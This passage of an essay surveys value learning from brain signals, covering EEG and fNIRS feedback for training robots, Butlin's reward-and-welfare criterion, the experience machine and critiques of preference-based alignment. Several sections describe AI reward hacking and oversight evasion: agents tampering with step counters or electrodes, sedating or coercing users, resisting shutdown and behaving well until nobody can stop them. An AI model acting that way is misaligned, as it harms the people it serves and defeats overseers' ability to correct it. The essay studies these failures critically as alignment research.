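People predict one another's values quite easily. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that this person doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because scorpions threaten health, which nearly everyone values. He argues that values have a rational structure in which many derive from a few more basic ones, so an AI could infer values from other values as well as from behaviour. This is persuasive for outcomes that nearly everyone wants to avoid, such as scorpions in the bedroom and catastrophes. In these cases, the AI mainly has to predict consequences,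 which AI systems should be good at.

De Font-Reaulx's account is less persuasive where the basic values are unclear or the brain doesn't calculate in this way. De Font-Reaulx considers the evidence that brains compute expected value in a common currency overwhelming, but Hayden and Niv would dispute this. The account also has difficulty with the landowners, who had to decide what owning land would mean from then on, because the formula takes the outcomes as given. Sotala's account handles this case better because it allows the concept itself to change.

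An AI that infers people's values from their beliefs will also inherit their false beliefs. De Font-Reaulx asks whether the AI should help someone smoke if she smokes only because she thinks smoking does little harm. He leaves the question open, but the AI could at least calculate what she would want with accurate beliefs, by putting the true risks into the formula. That would not help with a smoker who already knows the risks and wants to quit but keeps buying cigarettes.

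### The level at which values exist

All these accounts treat values as something the brain computes. Someone could accept their neuroscience and still reject that assumption. One critic argued this way against a proposal to identify values with valence, meaning how good or bad something feels. He found it plausible that the brain uses valence as a single scale for rating decisions and predictions, but denied that this made valence a value. In his view, values are patterns that people find when they describe someone as an agent, and they exist at a higher level than the process that produces that person's decisions.

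A man who values running might get up early for it, leave parties before midnight and be miserable when he injures his knee. A brain scan on a wet morning might detect only his reluctance to go out. His love of running is visible in his behavior over ten years, and perhaps no single signal in his brain corresponds to it.

The proposal's author accepted that the higher levels matter, but replied that values are *also* a neuroscientific problem, because something in the brain has to produce the patterns. The cash register example supports this reply. Whether the register is a broken adding machine depends on what it is for, but the lost carry inside it was good evidence about the answer. Brain data is therefore still useful as evidence of what someone values, but the objection counts against any proposal to pick one signal and have an AI promote it.

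The critic also doubted that designers need to know in advance what values are. He would rather build an AI that works out what they are by a process people have reason to trust. The author answered that without some understanding of what values are, nobody could tell whether to trust the process. Even a trustworthy process would have to deal with the smoker, who has spent years buying cigarettes and years trying to quit.

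## Brain signals as feedback for training AI

Engineers have already trained machines on brain signals. In most of their experiments, a person watches a robot or program work, and it learns from her brain activity instead of from ratings. This is a simpler use of brain signals than finding out whether a smoker really wants to quit.

Human ratings are one of the main ways to make AI systems do what people want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a system's outputs, a second program learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the system learns to produce outputs that the second program scores highly. Developers have used this method for ChatGPT and other chatbots. But rating takes time and interrupts what the person is doing. A brain signal might supply the same judgment while the person watches.

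### The error response

The usual signal is the error-related potential, a change in the brain's electrical activity when someone notices a mistake. Researchers record it with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages through electrodes on the scalp. *Brain Responses During Robot-Error Observation* (2017) describes its typical form as a fall in voltage, sometimes followed by a rise. The response is involuntary, so the person doesn't have to do anything to give feedback.

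Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, turns this response into a reward in two steps. A program called a decoder first learns to distinguish recordings of people who have just seen a robot make a mistake from recordings of people who haven't. Given a new recording, it estimates the probability $p$ that the person saw an error, and the reward is

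$$r = 1 - p.$$

If a robot arm knocks over a bottle and $p$ is 0.9, the arm gets a reward of 0.1. If it moves smoothly and $p$ is 0.2, it gets 0.8.

Kim used this reward to train a simulated arm to carry a can past four obstacles. The recordings came from 12 people, and for most of them the decoder was right 70% to 90% of the time. In the last third of training, an arm rewarded only for finishing and penalized for collisions never succeeded. With the brain-based reward added, it succeeded 39% of the time. A hand-designed reward for staying close to the ideal path did better, at 54%.

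However, the 12 people never saw this arm. Their recordings came from an older experiment with a real robot, and Kim replayed them during training. A replayed response can contain information about the new arm only if a program matches it to what the arm is doing. The result therefore shows that an arm can learn from a signal this noisy, but not that it can learn from someone watching it.

Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used the same recordings and varied the weight given to the brain signal. The arm's success rate was 22% without the signal, 37% at a moderate weight and 14% at the highest weight. Results varied so much between runs that even the improvement is uncertain. The arm also had the fewest collisions at the highest weight, which suggests that it had become too cautious to succeed often. In Kim's thesis,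 the highest weight worked best, so there is not yet a general rule for setting the weight.

Earlier experiments were simpler. *Maximizing BCI Human Feedback using Active Learning* (2020) mentions a robot that used error responses to learn to reach for points on a five-by-five grid. A 2015 study used error responses as rewards to teach prosthetic devices to move. In a 2017 experiment, a robot selecting an object changed its choice when the decoder detected an error response.

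### Near-infrared light

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the forehead to measure changes in blood oxygen in the prefrontal cortex. It tolerates movement better than EEG, but the signal lags several seconds behind events.

Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, recorded brain signals from 25 people while they watched or controlled a robot arm, a simulated moon lander and the game *Flappy Bird*. When people only watched, the program started to fail at a random moment. The researchers then tested whether decoders could use the signals to tell good performance from bad. The average F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was 0.67, compared with 0.50 for guessing. With three grades of performance, it was 0.46, compared with 0.33 for guessing.

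These scores are for people whose recordings helped train the decoder. For a new person, the score with two grades was between 0.44 and 0.54, which is about what guessing would achieve. Calibrating the decoder with a fifth of the new person's data raised the score to between 0.52 and 0.57. Some participants found watching the lander and the bird boring, which is a problem because the method relies on them noticing mistakes.

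That study didn't train an agent, but *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026) did. It used recordings from 21 people to help a simulated robot arm learn to pick up a cube, and tested three uses of the brain signal. Adding the signal to the reward made little or no difference. Using it to decide which past experiences the arm should learn from most helped a little. Using it to adjust the arm's estimates of how good each action was helped most. This advantage shrank when the researchers corrupted the decoder's output, so the brain signal was probably responsible for it. The signal was most useful at the very start of training and made no difference once the arm was moderately successful.

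The decoder learned from labels that compared the robot's actions with those of controllers that could already do the task. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that these labels may not match what the participants thought. If a participant preferred the arm to move slowly and the controllers moved it fast, a decoder that correctly detected her approval of a slow movement would have been marked wrong. A decoder with a perfect score would only have reproduced labels that the researchers could get from the controllers without recording anyone.

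### Dissatisfaction and surprise

In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring a preference. Ten people each looked at 130 computer-generated images with the instructions that had produced them, and pressed a button to say whether each image satisfied them. A decoder learned to predict their answers with 80.68% accuracy from two seconds of EEG ending just before the button press.

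The researchers then used the decoder to control an image generator. When the decoder classified someone as dissatisfied, a language model rewrote the instructions and the generator made another image. The share of images people found satisfactory rose from 65% to 92% with GPT-4o, and from 3% to 28% with an older generator. But the main results compare the final image with the first, and another attempt might have improved many images without any brain signal. The signal also indicated only that someone was dissatisfied, so the language model had to infer why.

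The participants rated each image twice, and the researchers discarded trials in which the two ratings differed. This makes sense when training a decoder, but it removes the cases in which people didn't know what they thought, where help would be most useful to a value learner.

In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured surprise instead. Twenty people drove in a virtual-reality simulator behind a car that braked without warning. Such surprises can produce a peak in EEG about 300 to 500 milliseconds later. The researchers trained a neural network to predict from images of the road when this response would be strong, then used its predictions as a penalty in training a self-driving car. They report that the car became better at avoiding collisions.

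This method could scale much further than the others because nobody has to wear electrodes while the car learns. But passengers can be surprised without disapproving of what the car did. A deer in the road startles them whether the car hits it or avoids it.

Error responses have a similar limitation. Suppose the smoker's AI assistant comes back from the kiosk without cigarettes. If she expected some, her brain may register an error, whether she is annoyed or relieved. If the assistant brings the usual packet, nothing unexpected happens, so the assistant is rewarded. It would learn to do what she expects, which may be the opposite of what she hopes for if she is trying to quit.

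In the robot experiments, this difference didn't matter, because the researchers had chosen the goal and everyone knew what it was. The experiments show that a machine can detect, with moderate accuracy, that a person has seen an error in a simple task. They don't show what the person values, or whether she thinks the task is worth doing.

### How many readings equal a button press

Suppose a decoder is right 70% of the time and its mistakes are independent of one another. To find out whether someone approves of a particular action, an AI could show it to her several times and go with the majority of the readings. Three readings give the right answer with a probability of

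$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784.$$

Reaching 95% accuracy takes 15 brain-signal readings, and reaching 99% takes 31. If people press the right button 95% of the time, one press is as accurate as 15 readings.

Training can tolerate more errors, because an AI can learn from averages without getting each judgment right. Suppose people approve of 60% of a robot's slow movements and 40% of its fast ones. With 70% accuracy, the decoder would report approval for $0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 54\%$ of the slow movements and 46% of the fast ones. The difference shrinks from 20 percentage points to 8, which is 0.4 times its true size. The number of trials needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so the AI needs about $1/0.4^2 \approx 6$ times as many readings as perfectly accurate button presses. At the 80.68% accuracy of the image study, it would need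 fewer than three times as many.

These figures are optimistic. By the fifteenth showing, a mistake may no longer produce much of an error response. And if the decoder classifies every sudden movement as an error, taking more readings won't correct it. Showing the action once to each of 15 people would avoid the weakening response, but the AI would then learn the group's opinion rather than any one person's.

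### Rewards from measurements

Some researchers want to use measured signals to train much more powerful systems. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, expect future AI agents to learn mostly from their own experience. In their chapter *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they propose rewards "grounded" in measurable quantities in the world, such as profit, exam results, heart rate, or pleasure and pain. If a user asks an agent to improve her fitness, a neural network might calculate the agent's reward from her heart rate, sleep and step count. The network would also adjust the reward based on how satisfied she said she was.

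In an interview, Silver applied this to the example of an AI that covers the world in paperclips because someone asked for as many as possible. He said that if the system's overall goal was human well-being, and it understood people's signals of distress and happiness, it would change course as soon as the paperclips began to upset them. He didn't claim to have the answers, and said that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

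Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that the plan would fail. An agent rewarded for the user's step count could attach her step counter to a paint shaker, or force her to exercise and prevent her from switching the agent off. An agent rewarded for her Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. If the reward includes signals of happiness, the agent can change people so that they produce more of those signals.

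Silver and Sutton could reply that the user's feedback would lead the network to choose a better combination of signals, but Byrnes answers that this doesn't help if every combination rewards something dangerous. The feedback is also a signal, which the agent can raise by forcing people to approve.

He accepts that engineers can deal with such problems today by switching off an agent that misbehaves, changing the reward and trying again. He expects this to stop working once an agent can plan well enough to anticipate being switched off, because it would then plan to avoid that, and might behave well until nobody could stop it. He also considers rewards that cover only the next hour, which would give the agent less reason to seize control, but thinks they would sacrifice the long-term planning that makes such agents attractive.

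The main disagreement is about whether people will still be able to correct an agent when it is much more capable than they are. A commenter suggested that developers may have to solve the problem of gamed rewards before they can build extremely capable systems, in which case the solution would arrive in time. Byrnes thinks ordinary corrections can make current systems more honest, but he worries about later systems that rely much more on reinforcement learning. His argument shows that adding another sensor, including one for the brain, isn't enough. It doesn't prove that no reward would work, and he believes a safe one probably exists.

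### Changing the person or the sensor

Several steps separate a robot's action from its reward. The action affects the world, the person notices, her brain responds, the electrodes pick up the response, and the decoder turns it into a number. The robot can raise the number by acting better or by interfering with any of the later steps.

Error responses are especially vulnerable because their absence counts as approval. Suppose a household robot gets Kim's reward once a minute. When it works well and its owner is watching, $p$ averages 0.1, so it earns $600 \times 0.9 = 540$ in a ten-hour day. If it loosens an electrode and the decoder gives the flat signal a $p$ of 0.02, it earns 588. Putting the owner to sleep might work just as well. A robot that compares plans only by their reward will choose either over tidying the kitchen, even if it isn't hostile to its owner and its learning algorithm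 works correctly.

The simulated arms couldn't do this because they couldn't reach their electrodes and were far too limited to plan it. A more capable system might also find subtler methods, such as gradually getting its owner used to bad work so that she stops noticing mistakes.

The driving experiment suggests one defence. Its reward comes from a predictor that has finished learning, so the car gains nothing by drugging its passengers. But the car could still exploit the predictor's mistakes by finding situations where it predicts no surprise but a person would be terrified. The car could also avoid surprises by not setting off. Zhuang and colleagues include a separate term for idling in the reward.

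A better defence is to treat the brain signal as evidence of what a person wants, rather than as something to increase. An AI trying to find out whether its owner liked a clean kitchen would have no reason to loosen an electrode, because it would only lose information. Value learning is supposed to give an AI this aim. But the AI then needs to know how the signal relates to what the owner wants, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that working this out requires assumptions that observation can't supply.

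### Cheaper sources

In late 2026, the main alternatives to brain data are text, ratings, interviews and written principles, all of which are cheaper to collect. Language models learn from huge amounts of text before anyone rates their answers. Byrnes points out in his reply to Silver and Sutton that the models inherit many of their tendencies from the people who wrote that text, which he considers some reason for optimism about current models. Text also contains many descriptions of what it is like to want a cigarette and wish one didn't.

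Ratings add people's judgments of particular answers, usually with a single click. Interviewers can also ask for reasons. The smoker might explain that she wants to quit but not in the week of her exams, or that she wants the AI to refuse her even if she begs. She could say either in a sentence, but a signal that means only "error" or "no error" could take hundreds of trials to convey the same thing. Written principles can specify what an AI should do when a person's wishes conflict, and people can read them and object, which they can't do with a decoder.

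All of these sources have weaknesses. People misreport their reasons, raters may mix up means and ends, and whoever writes the principles may impose their own views. Brain signals don't avoid these problems if the decoder is trained on people's own ratings. Santaniello and colleagues leave comparing brain signals with other kinds of human feedback to future work, so it is unclear whether they would have worked better than ratings even for their robot.

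*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes using brain data on a much larger scale, by training foundation models (the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots) directly on it. A more modest version would give headsets to people who already rate a model's answers. The recordings might reveal reactions that raters keep to themselves, like those of the people who noticed that a picture was the wrong one but politely explained why they had chosen it. This seems worth trying, but researchers would need to check the hidden reactions, for example by telling raters what the decoder had detected and asking whether it was right.

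### People who cannot speak

The case for brain data is stronger when someone can't speak or press a button. Zhang and colleagues have in mind people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that gradually takes away movement and speech but often leaves thinking and preferences intact. For them, a yes-or-no signal that is right 80% of the time could be much better than having no way to answer.

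However, the ten participants were healthy, and the decoder learned from their button presses, which some of the intended users couldn't provide. A decoder trained on other people would avoid this problem. The near-infrared decoders worked poorly on new people, but Kim's EEG decoders did well on a participant after learning only from the other 11. Nobody in these studies tested whether such decoders would work for people with a serious neurological illness. Mistakes would also matter more for users who can't speak, because they can't easily tell the AI that it has misunderstood them.

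For everyone else, the method has considerable drawbacks. The studies of 2025 and 2026 had between 10 and 25 participants, and the image study needed about an hour and a half with each person to collect 130 judgments. Participants in both near-infrared studies were aged 19 to 27. Zhuang and colleagues recruited 32 people but excluded 12 who felt sick in the simulator or weren't engaged enough in the driving. An AI trained on such groups would learn mostly about young people who can tolerate headsets.

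Consent is harder to obtain for brain recordings than for ratings. Someone wearing electrodes can't withhold a reaction the way a rater can skip a question. They may also be unable to foresee what future decoders will extract from the recording.

### Rules on neural data

UNESCO adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology at its General Conference in Samarkand in November 2025. Smedley (2025), writing for UNESCO's UK commission, calls it the first global framework of its kind and says it entered into force on 12 November. According to the UK National Commission for UNESCO (2026), it includes protections for neural data and for information that could reveal mental states. The second category seems broad enough to include measurements that don't come directly from the brain, such as pupil size.

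Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* explains that the Recommendation is addressed to companies and research organisations as well as governments, and that it covers neurotechnology from design to disposal. The Recommendation isn't legally binding, so enforceable duties have to come from national laws, but neural data can travel around the world in milliseconds, according to a brochure from the UK National Commission for UNESCO and its Canadian and German counterparts.

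Suppose the smoker agrees to wear a headset while a robot learns to tidy her kitchen. The headset's recording might also show how she reacts to a packet of cigarettes on the table, and a tobacco company might pay for that information. The Recommendation gives her grounds to object, but whether she could stop the sale would depend on the laws that apply to her, the robot's maker and the buyer.

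## Whether what the brain rewards is good for the person

Suppose a headset could read the smoker's reward function perfectly. An AI could then arrange her life to give her as much reward as possible. Whether it should depends on Authority, the premise that an AI should serve what researchers recover from the brain.

### Butlin's criterion

*AI Alignment and Human Reward* (Butlin, 2021) examines whether what the brain rewards is good for the person. People treat things as valuable in several ways, so telling an AI to "learn what people value" is too vague. Butlin lists four classes of things people value, which the smoker can illustrate.

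| Way of valuing | Butlin's examples | The smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | Dispositions to choose one thing over another | She buys a packet most days |
| Evaluative attitudes | Desires, intentions, beliefs about what is good | She wants to stop |
| Evaluative representations below the level of conscious thought | The values of actions and outcomes in reinforcement learning | Her brain stores a high value for reaching for her purse |
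| Dispositions to treat stimuli as valuable | Reward functions, dispositions to take pleasure in things | Nicotine strengthens whatever she did to get it |

Butlin's criterion is that a set of someone's values is a good target only if a life that scored highly on it would be good for that person. This criterion is demanding because an AI will look for the highest-scoring life it can bring about, which may be one that nobody had in mind. A target therefore fails if it gives a terrible life a high score, even if it scores every ordinary life sensibly.

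Applying the criterion requires some idea of what a good life is. Hedonists think it consists of pleasure, desire theorists think it consists of getting what one wants, and others draw up lists of things that are good for people whether or not they want them. Butlin uses such lists as a rough check. They include experiential goods (pleasure, happiness, aesthetic experience), social goods (friendship, virtue) and "perfectionist" goods, such as knowledge, achievement and excellence in work or play.

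He includes only innate rewards in a person's reward function. Food, sex and some social interactions count as rewards, and injury and illness count as negative rewards. Books, sports and particular friendships don't count, because people have to learn to value them. Leaving out learned values gives the reward function a claim to authority, because it then contains the smoker's most fundamental values. Her other values grew out of it and depend on what she happened to experience.

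A life full of reward might also be a good one. If people get high levels of social reward only from real friends and relatives, such a life would include good relationships, as well as plenty of food and little physical suffering. It would presumably also be happy. Butlin thinks the perfectionist goods are the most likely to be missing, but he sees some hope for them too. Psychologists have long argued that people are motivated to pursue learning, exploration and play for their own sake, and some theorists explain part of this by proposing that progress in learning is itself rewarding. If so, a high-reward life would include acquiring knowledge and developing abilities.

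In that theory, however, the brain rewards improvement rather than skill. Suppose a pianist makes 40 mistakes in a piece one week and 30 the next, and her reward is the improvement, 10. A year later she plays it almost perfectly every week, so she has almost nothing left to improve and gets no reward. An AI that promoted this reward would move her to the violin as soon as her progress slowed, and then to the trumpet, so she would learn a great deal but never play anything well.

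### Three doubts about reward

Butlin's first doubt is about where the agent ends and its environment begins. In standard reinforcement learning, the agent receives the reward from outside, as a number. A sandwich provides no such number, so the brain has to infer from taste and other sensations that something rewarding has happened, and then generate the signal itself. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, therefore compares the theory's agent to a little person inside the head. On his view, an electrode that produced the signal could make a life highly rewarding. If the agent is instead the whole person, the sandwich itself is the reward, and the electrode only imitates the brain's response to it.

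Nicotine acts on the dopamine system directly, so it could count as either a strong reward or a false one, depending on how one defines reward. Recordings of a smoker's brain would look the same in both cases. A designer could stipulate that only real food and real company count as rewards. That would be a better target, but the designer would have chosen it because it leads to better lives, so the choice would depend on the designer's own idea of a good life.

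The second doubt is about how pleasure relates to reward. If pleasure is reward, any very pleasant life is highly rewarding, even a simulated one. This doesn't follow if pleasure is only a signal of reward, or one kind of reward among several. In a later talk, *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin describes pleasant and unpleasant experiences as states that evaluate something and motivate a response, for example by making an animal learn to repeat what it did. That sounds more like a signal. He also holds that feeling motivated to do something is not itself pleasant or unpleasant, which fits the distinction between wanting and liking.

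His third doubt is whether people have a reward function at all, since several learning systems may use different ones and the whole framework may fit people badly. Better experiments might remove this doubt but would not remove the first, because it is about what to call a reward once everything has been measured.

### The experience machine

Butlin's other check uses Nozick's experience machine. Many philosophers judge that a life of simulated experience would not be good, however pleasant, so Butlin is wary of any target that would rate such a life highly.

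Whether a quantity in the brain favours the machine depends on when an AI measures it. The post *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes a *target state*, such as eating an ice cream, from a *success metric*, such as the reward signal that eating it causes. The machine supplies the success metric without the target state. Someone who hasn't entered the machine has had no reward from it. As *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* explains, such an agent can't evaluate its reward function on an imaginary situation and has to predict the reward from experience. The candidates from earlier sections would probably give these results.

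| Quantity | When someone offers her the machine | Once she is inside |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, as a signal in the brain | No reading yet | High |
| Reward, as real food and company | No reading yet | Low |
| Subjective value signal | Low, if she would pay to stay out | High, since she would pay for what she seems to see |
| Wanting | Weak, until something becomes a cue for the machine | Strong |
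| Liking | None yet, apart from any pleasure in the idea | High |
| Model-based valuation | Depends on her goals | High, if she thinks it is real |
| Model-free and Pavlovian valuation | Little or none, since she has never tried it | High |
| Innate drives | No reading yet | Mostly satisfied, if someone feeds her |
| Learned concepts | Low, if she cares about having real friends | High, if she can't tell the difference |

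An AI that tried to keep any of these readings high for the rest of her life would put her in the machine, except for reward in the sense of real food and company, which isn't a brain signal. An AI that respected her valuation from before she entered might leave her outside, provided that it used her goals or her concepts, which can refer to things beyond her own experience, such as whether her brother is well. If she wants him to be well, she can foresee that the machine would only make her believe he is.

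The thought experiment doesn't prove that she should stay out. She may refuse because she is afraid the machine will break down, and a hedonist will say that refusing is a mistake. But anyone who shares the common judgment that she should stay out has a reason not to want an AI to maximise most of the quantities in the table.

### From fact to norm

Put as an argument, the step from neuroscience to advice for an AI looks like this.

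1. The smoker's brain assigns a high value to something.
2. Whatever her brain values in this way is good for her.
3. An AI should promote what is good for her.
4. Therefore, an AI should promote that thing.

Experiments can support only the first line. The second line has most of the problems. The third is plausible for a personal assistant, within limits set by the person's consent and other people's interests.

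What the brain rewards may not show what is good for a person. The post *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward shapes a learning system and does not express how good an outcome is. When a robot gets a reward for putting rubbish away, the reward strengthens whatever made it notice the rubbish, look for it and pick it up, but is not an estimate of how good a tidy room is. If brains work similarly, nicotine trains a smoker to reach for cigarettes without any part of her judging them to be good.

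Hedonism would connect what the brain rewards to what is good for a person by holding that only pleasure is good for her. It has the same problems as promoting liking, such as the case of the drinkers who still enjoyed alcohol, though a hedonist can answer that their later misery may outweigh the pleasure. A hedonist also has to accept that life in an experience machine, which simulates pleasant experiences, would be better for a person than a real life with less pleasure.

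According to desire theories, a person's life goes well when the things she wants are actually so. If she wants real friends, the simulated friends in an experience machine wouldn't satisfy that desire. But the theory needs a rule for conflicting desires, such as when a smoker wants a cigarette and also wants to quit. Counting the stronger desire would favour the craving whenever she is near a shop that sells cigarettes.

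Reflective endorsement supplies such a rule: a desire has authority if the person would stand by it after learning the facts and thinking them over. It gives authority to the smoker's wish to quit but not to her craving. I suspect most people would choose this rule. Someone must still decide how long she should reflect, in what mood, and who may argue with her meanwhile, and these choices could change which desires she endorses.

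An AI may not need a complete answer. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* distinguishes a maximalist aim from a minimalist one, which is to tie AI to some plausible scheme of human values and avoid unsafe outcomes. Knowing that injury and isolation are bad for people may be enough for the minimalist aim, even if nobody should maximise the reward function that contains that knowledge.

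In the talk *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) tries to narrow the gap between what the brain rewards and what is good for the person by reinterpreting the reward signal. He notes that theorists expect reward to be simple enough to match the brain's innate signals and also to be what a person is ultimately trying to achieve. If the signal were both, people would pursue science and love only as means of setting it off. He proposes that reward signals, like sight, are *evidence* about a hidden quantity, "basic value", which the mind tries to estimate and obtain. On this view, a person who knows that an electrode produced the signal can discount it like an optical illusion.

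Learning values from reward signals works only if the signals are right on average. Suppose that a doughnut has a basic value of −1 for someone whose mind aims at healthy eating. If the signal is −4 half the time and +2 the other half, its average is −1, and she will learn the correct value after eating enough doughnuts. If the signal responds only to sugar and is always +2, she will settle on +2 however many she eats, and reading "600 calories" on the box may help her more than eating another. De Font-Reaulx gives sugar as an example of this failure, and nicotine seems to be another.

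His account explains how a person could regard her own reward signals as mistaken. But basic value is only what her mind aims at, and he doesn't claim that this is really good. He imagines Kurt, whose mind aims at holiness. That aim explains Kurt's behaviour even if holiness doesn't exist, and an AI would still have to decide whether to help him pursue it.

### What evolution did to our values

Natural selection shaped innate drives, which some philosophers think is a reason to distrust them. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, illustrate the reasoning with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Evolutionary debunking arguments hold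 that our values lack justification for a similar reason, because they were strongly influenced by natural selection, which favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not it was morally correct.

Local debunking arguments target particular values, such as retribution, selfishness or the preference for our own species, while global ones target all of morality. If a global argument is sound, nobody can make a reasonable guess about which values to give an AI. Asking the AI to follow "the true moral theory" doesn't help, because that decision also rests on our values. Dale and Saad regard the global arguments as arguably the least plausible. They stress that debunking arguments are extremely controversial, but think even an unsound one can matter if it changes what people or AIs believe.

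A value learner that starts from the brain's reward function is especially exposed to doubts about evolved values, since selection influenced innate rewards most directly. One reply is that values may depend on our attitudes, as etiquette does. A different evolutionary history would have given us different manners, but that doesn't make ours mistaken, because there is no independent truth about manners. This reply is fairly strong for the smoker's own good, which plausibly depends on what she cares about, but weaker for what she owes to others. Dale and Saad add that even if values do depend on attitudes, the reply doesn't protect all of them, because people might drop some values on learning where they came from.

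*Grounding value learning in evolutionary psychology* draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. It proposes defining human values scientifically, by explaining why people have them. This might lead to a "theory of errors" about when people go wrong, for instance in conditions unlike those they evolved in. Smoking is a plausible example. But if reproductive success is the standard, contraception is also an error, and few people would want an AI to correct it.

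An AI that had learned our values perfectly might also encounter debunking arguments later. Dale and Saad worry that an AI trained to reject prejudice against other species because it comes from tribal instincts might go on to reject the importance of friends and family for the same reason. Inverse reinforcement learning wouldn't prevent this, since an AI that learns the right values may not keep them. They would rather have AIs respond too little to such arguments than too much, because one bad response could make a safe AI dangerous, and responding correctly wouldn't make a dangerous AI safe.

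They suggest a parliament of AIs with different outlooks that can act only when most or all of them agree. In their illustration, three copies of GPT-4 play a utilitarian, a believer in moral rules and a defender of common sense. The testers invent evidence that we think early death is bad only because of an evolutionary accident, then ask the three to vote on killing a person for a slightly larger budget, without telling them the person is fictional. One vote against is enough to stop the killing. The method relies on inaction being safer than action, which is often not the case when driving on a motorway, for example.

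### The case against preferences as the target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to making any person's preferences the target of alignment. Much of their argument also applies to a number read from the brain.

Some values don't fit on one scale. One example is the choice between a democratic country where one risks poverty and a secure country without political freedom. A person may prefer neither but not regard them as equal. If both were worth exactly 50 to her, an extra \$100 in one country would make it the better choice, but it probably wouldn't help her decide. An AI that assigned each option a number would wrongly report that she preferred one or valued them equally.

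Rewards also have trouble with commitments. The usual formula adds up the reward of each situation $s_t$ and action $a_t$:

$$U = \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(s_t, a_t).$$

Suppose a smoker promises her brother on Monday to quit. A cigarette on Tuesday gets the same reward as it would have without the promise, unless the description of Tuesday's situation includes the promise. A designer can add it, but must know in advance which parts of her past will matter.

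Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that people construct preferences out of reasons. In their model, a person evaluates the options by concepts such as health, honesty and beauty, weighs these evaluations against one another where she can, and then decides. An AI that recorded only the decision could not predict how she would weigh them in a new situation. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, similarly argues that neither the expected value of a person's actions nor the intrinsic reward of outcomes fully captures her values.

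Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned rewards for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost. Even buying groceries can raise the question of what is good for the person, as when a smoker's list includes cigarettes. For a general assistant, they propose a different target, the ideal of a good assistant, which admits uncertainty about what someone wants, leaves hard choices to her, puts her values before her immediate requests when they conflict, and refuses to harm other people. The assistant uses her preferences as information for doing this job.

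The ideal of a good assistant gives the smoker's AI some sensible guidance, but it leaves open whether the AI should buy her cigarettes. One good assistant might refuse because she wants to quit, and another might buy them out of respect for her freedom. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society will have to decide collectively what the ideal requires. The smoker may disagree with that decision, and the assistant still has to find out what her values are.

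### Evidence about mistakes

A defender of neuroscience can accept nearly all of these criticisms and still argue that brain data could help an AI recognise when someone is ignorant, craving or making a mistake. On this view, the data were never meant to be the AI's target.

Craving is the most promising case. If a cigarette produces strong wanting and little liking, the AI has some evidence that the smoker isn't buying it for enjoyment. Suppose that she later regrets half of her purchases. A strong craving at the sight of the packet precedes 80% of those she regrets and 40% of those she stands by. When the AI detects the craving, the odds of regret rise from 1 to 1 to

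$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.4} = 2,$$

or a probability of about 67%. Now suppose that the evening before, she had asked the AI not to buy any, as she does before 90% of the purchases she regrets and 30% of the others. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds triple to 6 to 1, or about 86%.

In this example, her request is stronger evidence than the scan, but the scan still adds something, and it would add more for someone who can't predict her own cravings or is ashamed to mention them. The AI learned what craving means by comparing it with regret, so the calculation includes a normative assumption that her later judgment is the standard. That assumption is reasonable for her, but less reasonable for a man who regrets every party because his parents taught him that dancing is sinful.

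Brain data are less useful for detecting ignorance. If the smoker believes that light cigarettes are harmless, the AI can find this out by asking her, then tell her that they are harmful. It can also give more weight to decisions she made after long thought, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend. A brain recording that distinguished deliberation from habit might help identify those decisions.

If the AI treats the signals as evidence, it no longer has to choose between the craving and the considered judgment by comparing their sizes. In the earlier example, the craving was worth +2 and the judgment −1, so adding them favoured buying. The AI can now use the +2 to explain why the smoker keeps buying cigarettes she has asked it not to buy. It might offer to hold her money until she has passed the kiosk.

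A second smoker knows the risks, enjoys every cigarette, and on reflection would rather smoke than live a few years longer. His dopamine system may respond to packets just as strongly as the first smoker's. If the AI treated that response as proof of a mistake, it would override him too. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reports that public health experts regard preferences for smoking as products of addiction, misinformation and people's surroundings, and therefore as legitimate to change. That view may justify a warning on the packet, but it is a weaker justification for an AI refusing to buy him the cigarettes he has calmly asked for.

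### When the AI changes what people value

Reflective endorsement is harder to use when the AI has influenced the reflection. Kanwal and Tran argue that preferences form through interaction and aren't simply there to be discovered. They describe several layers of preference, from momentary urges through practical goals and identity to abstract values, all of which can change. In classic experiments, after people chose between two things, they valued the chosen one more and the rejected one less. Later research found this effect mainly when people's initial preferences were weak, and brain imaging suggests that difficult choices can lastingly change how the brain represents value.

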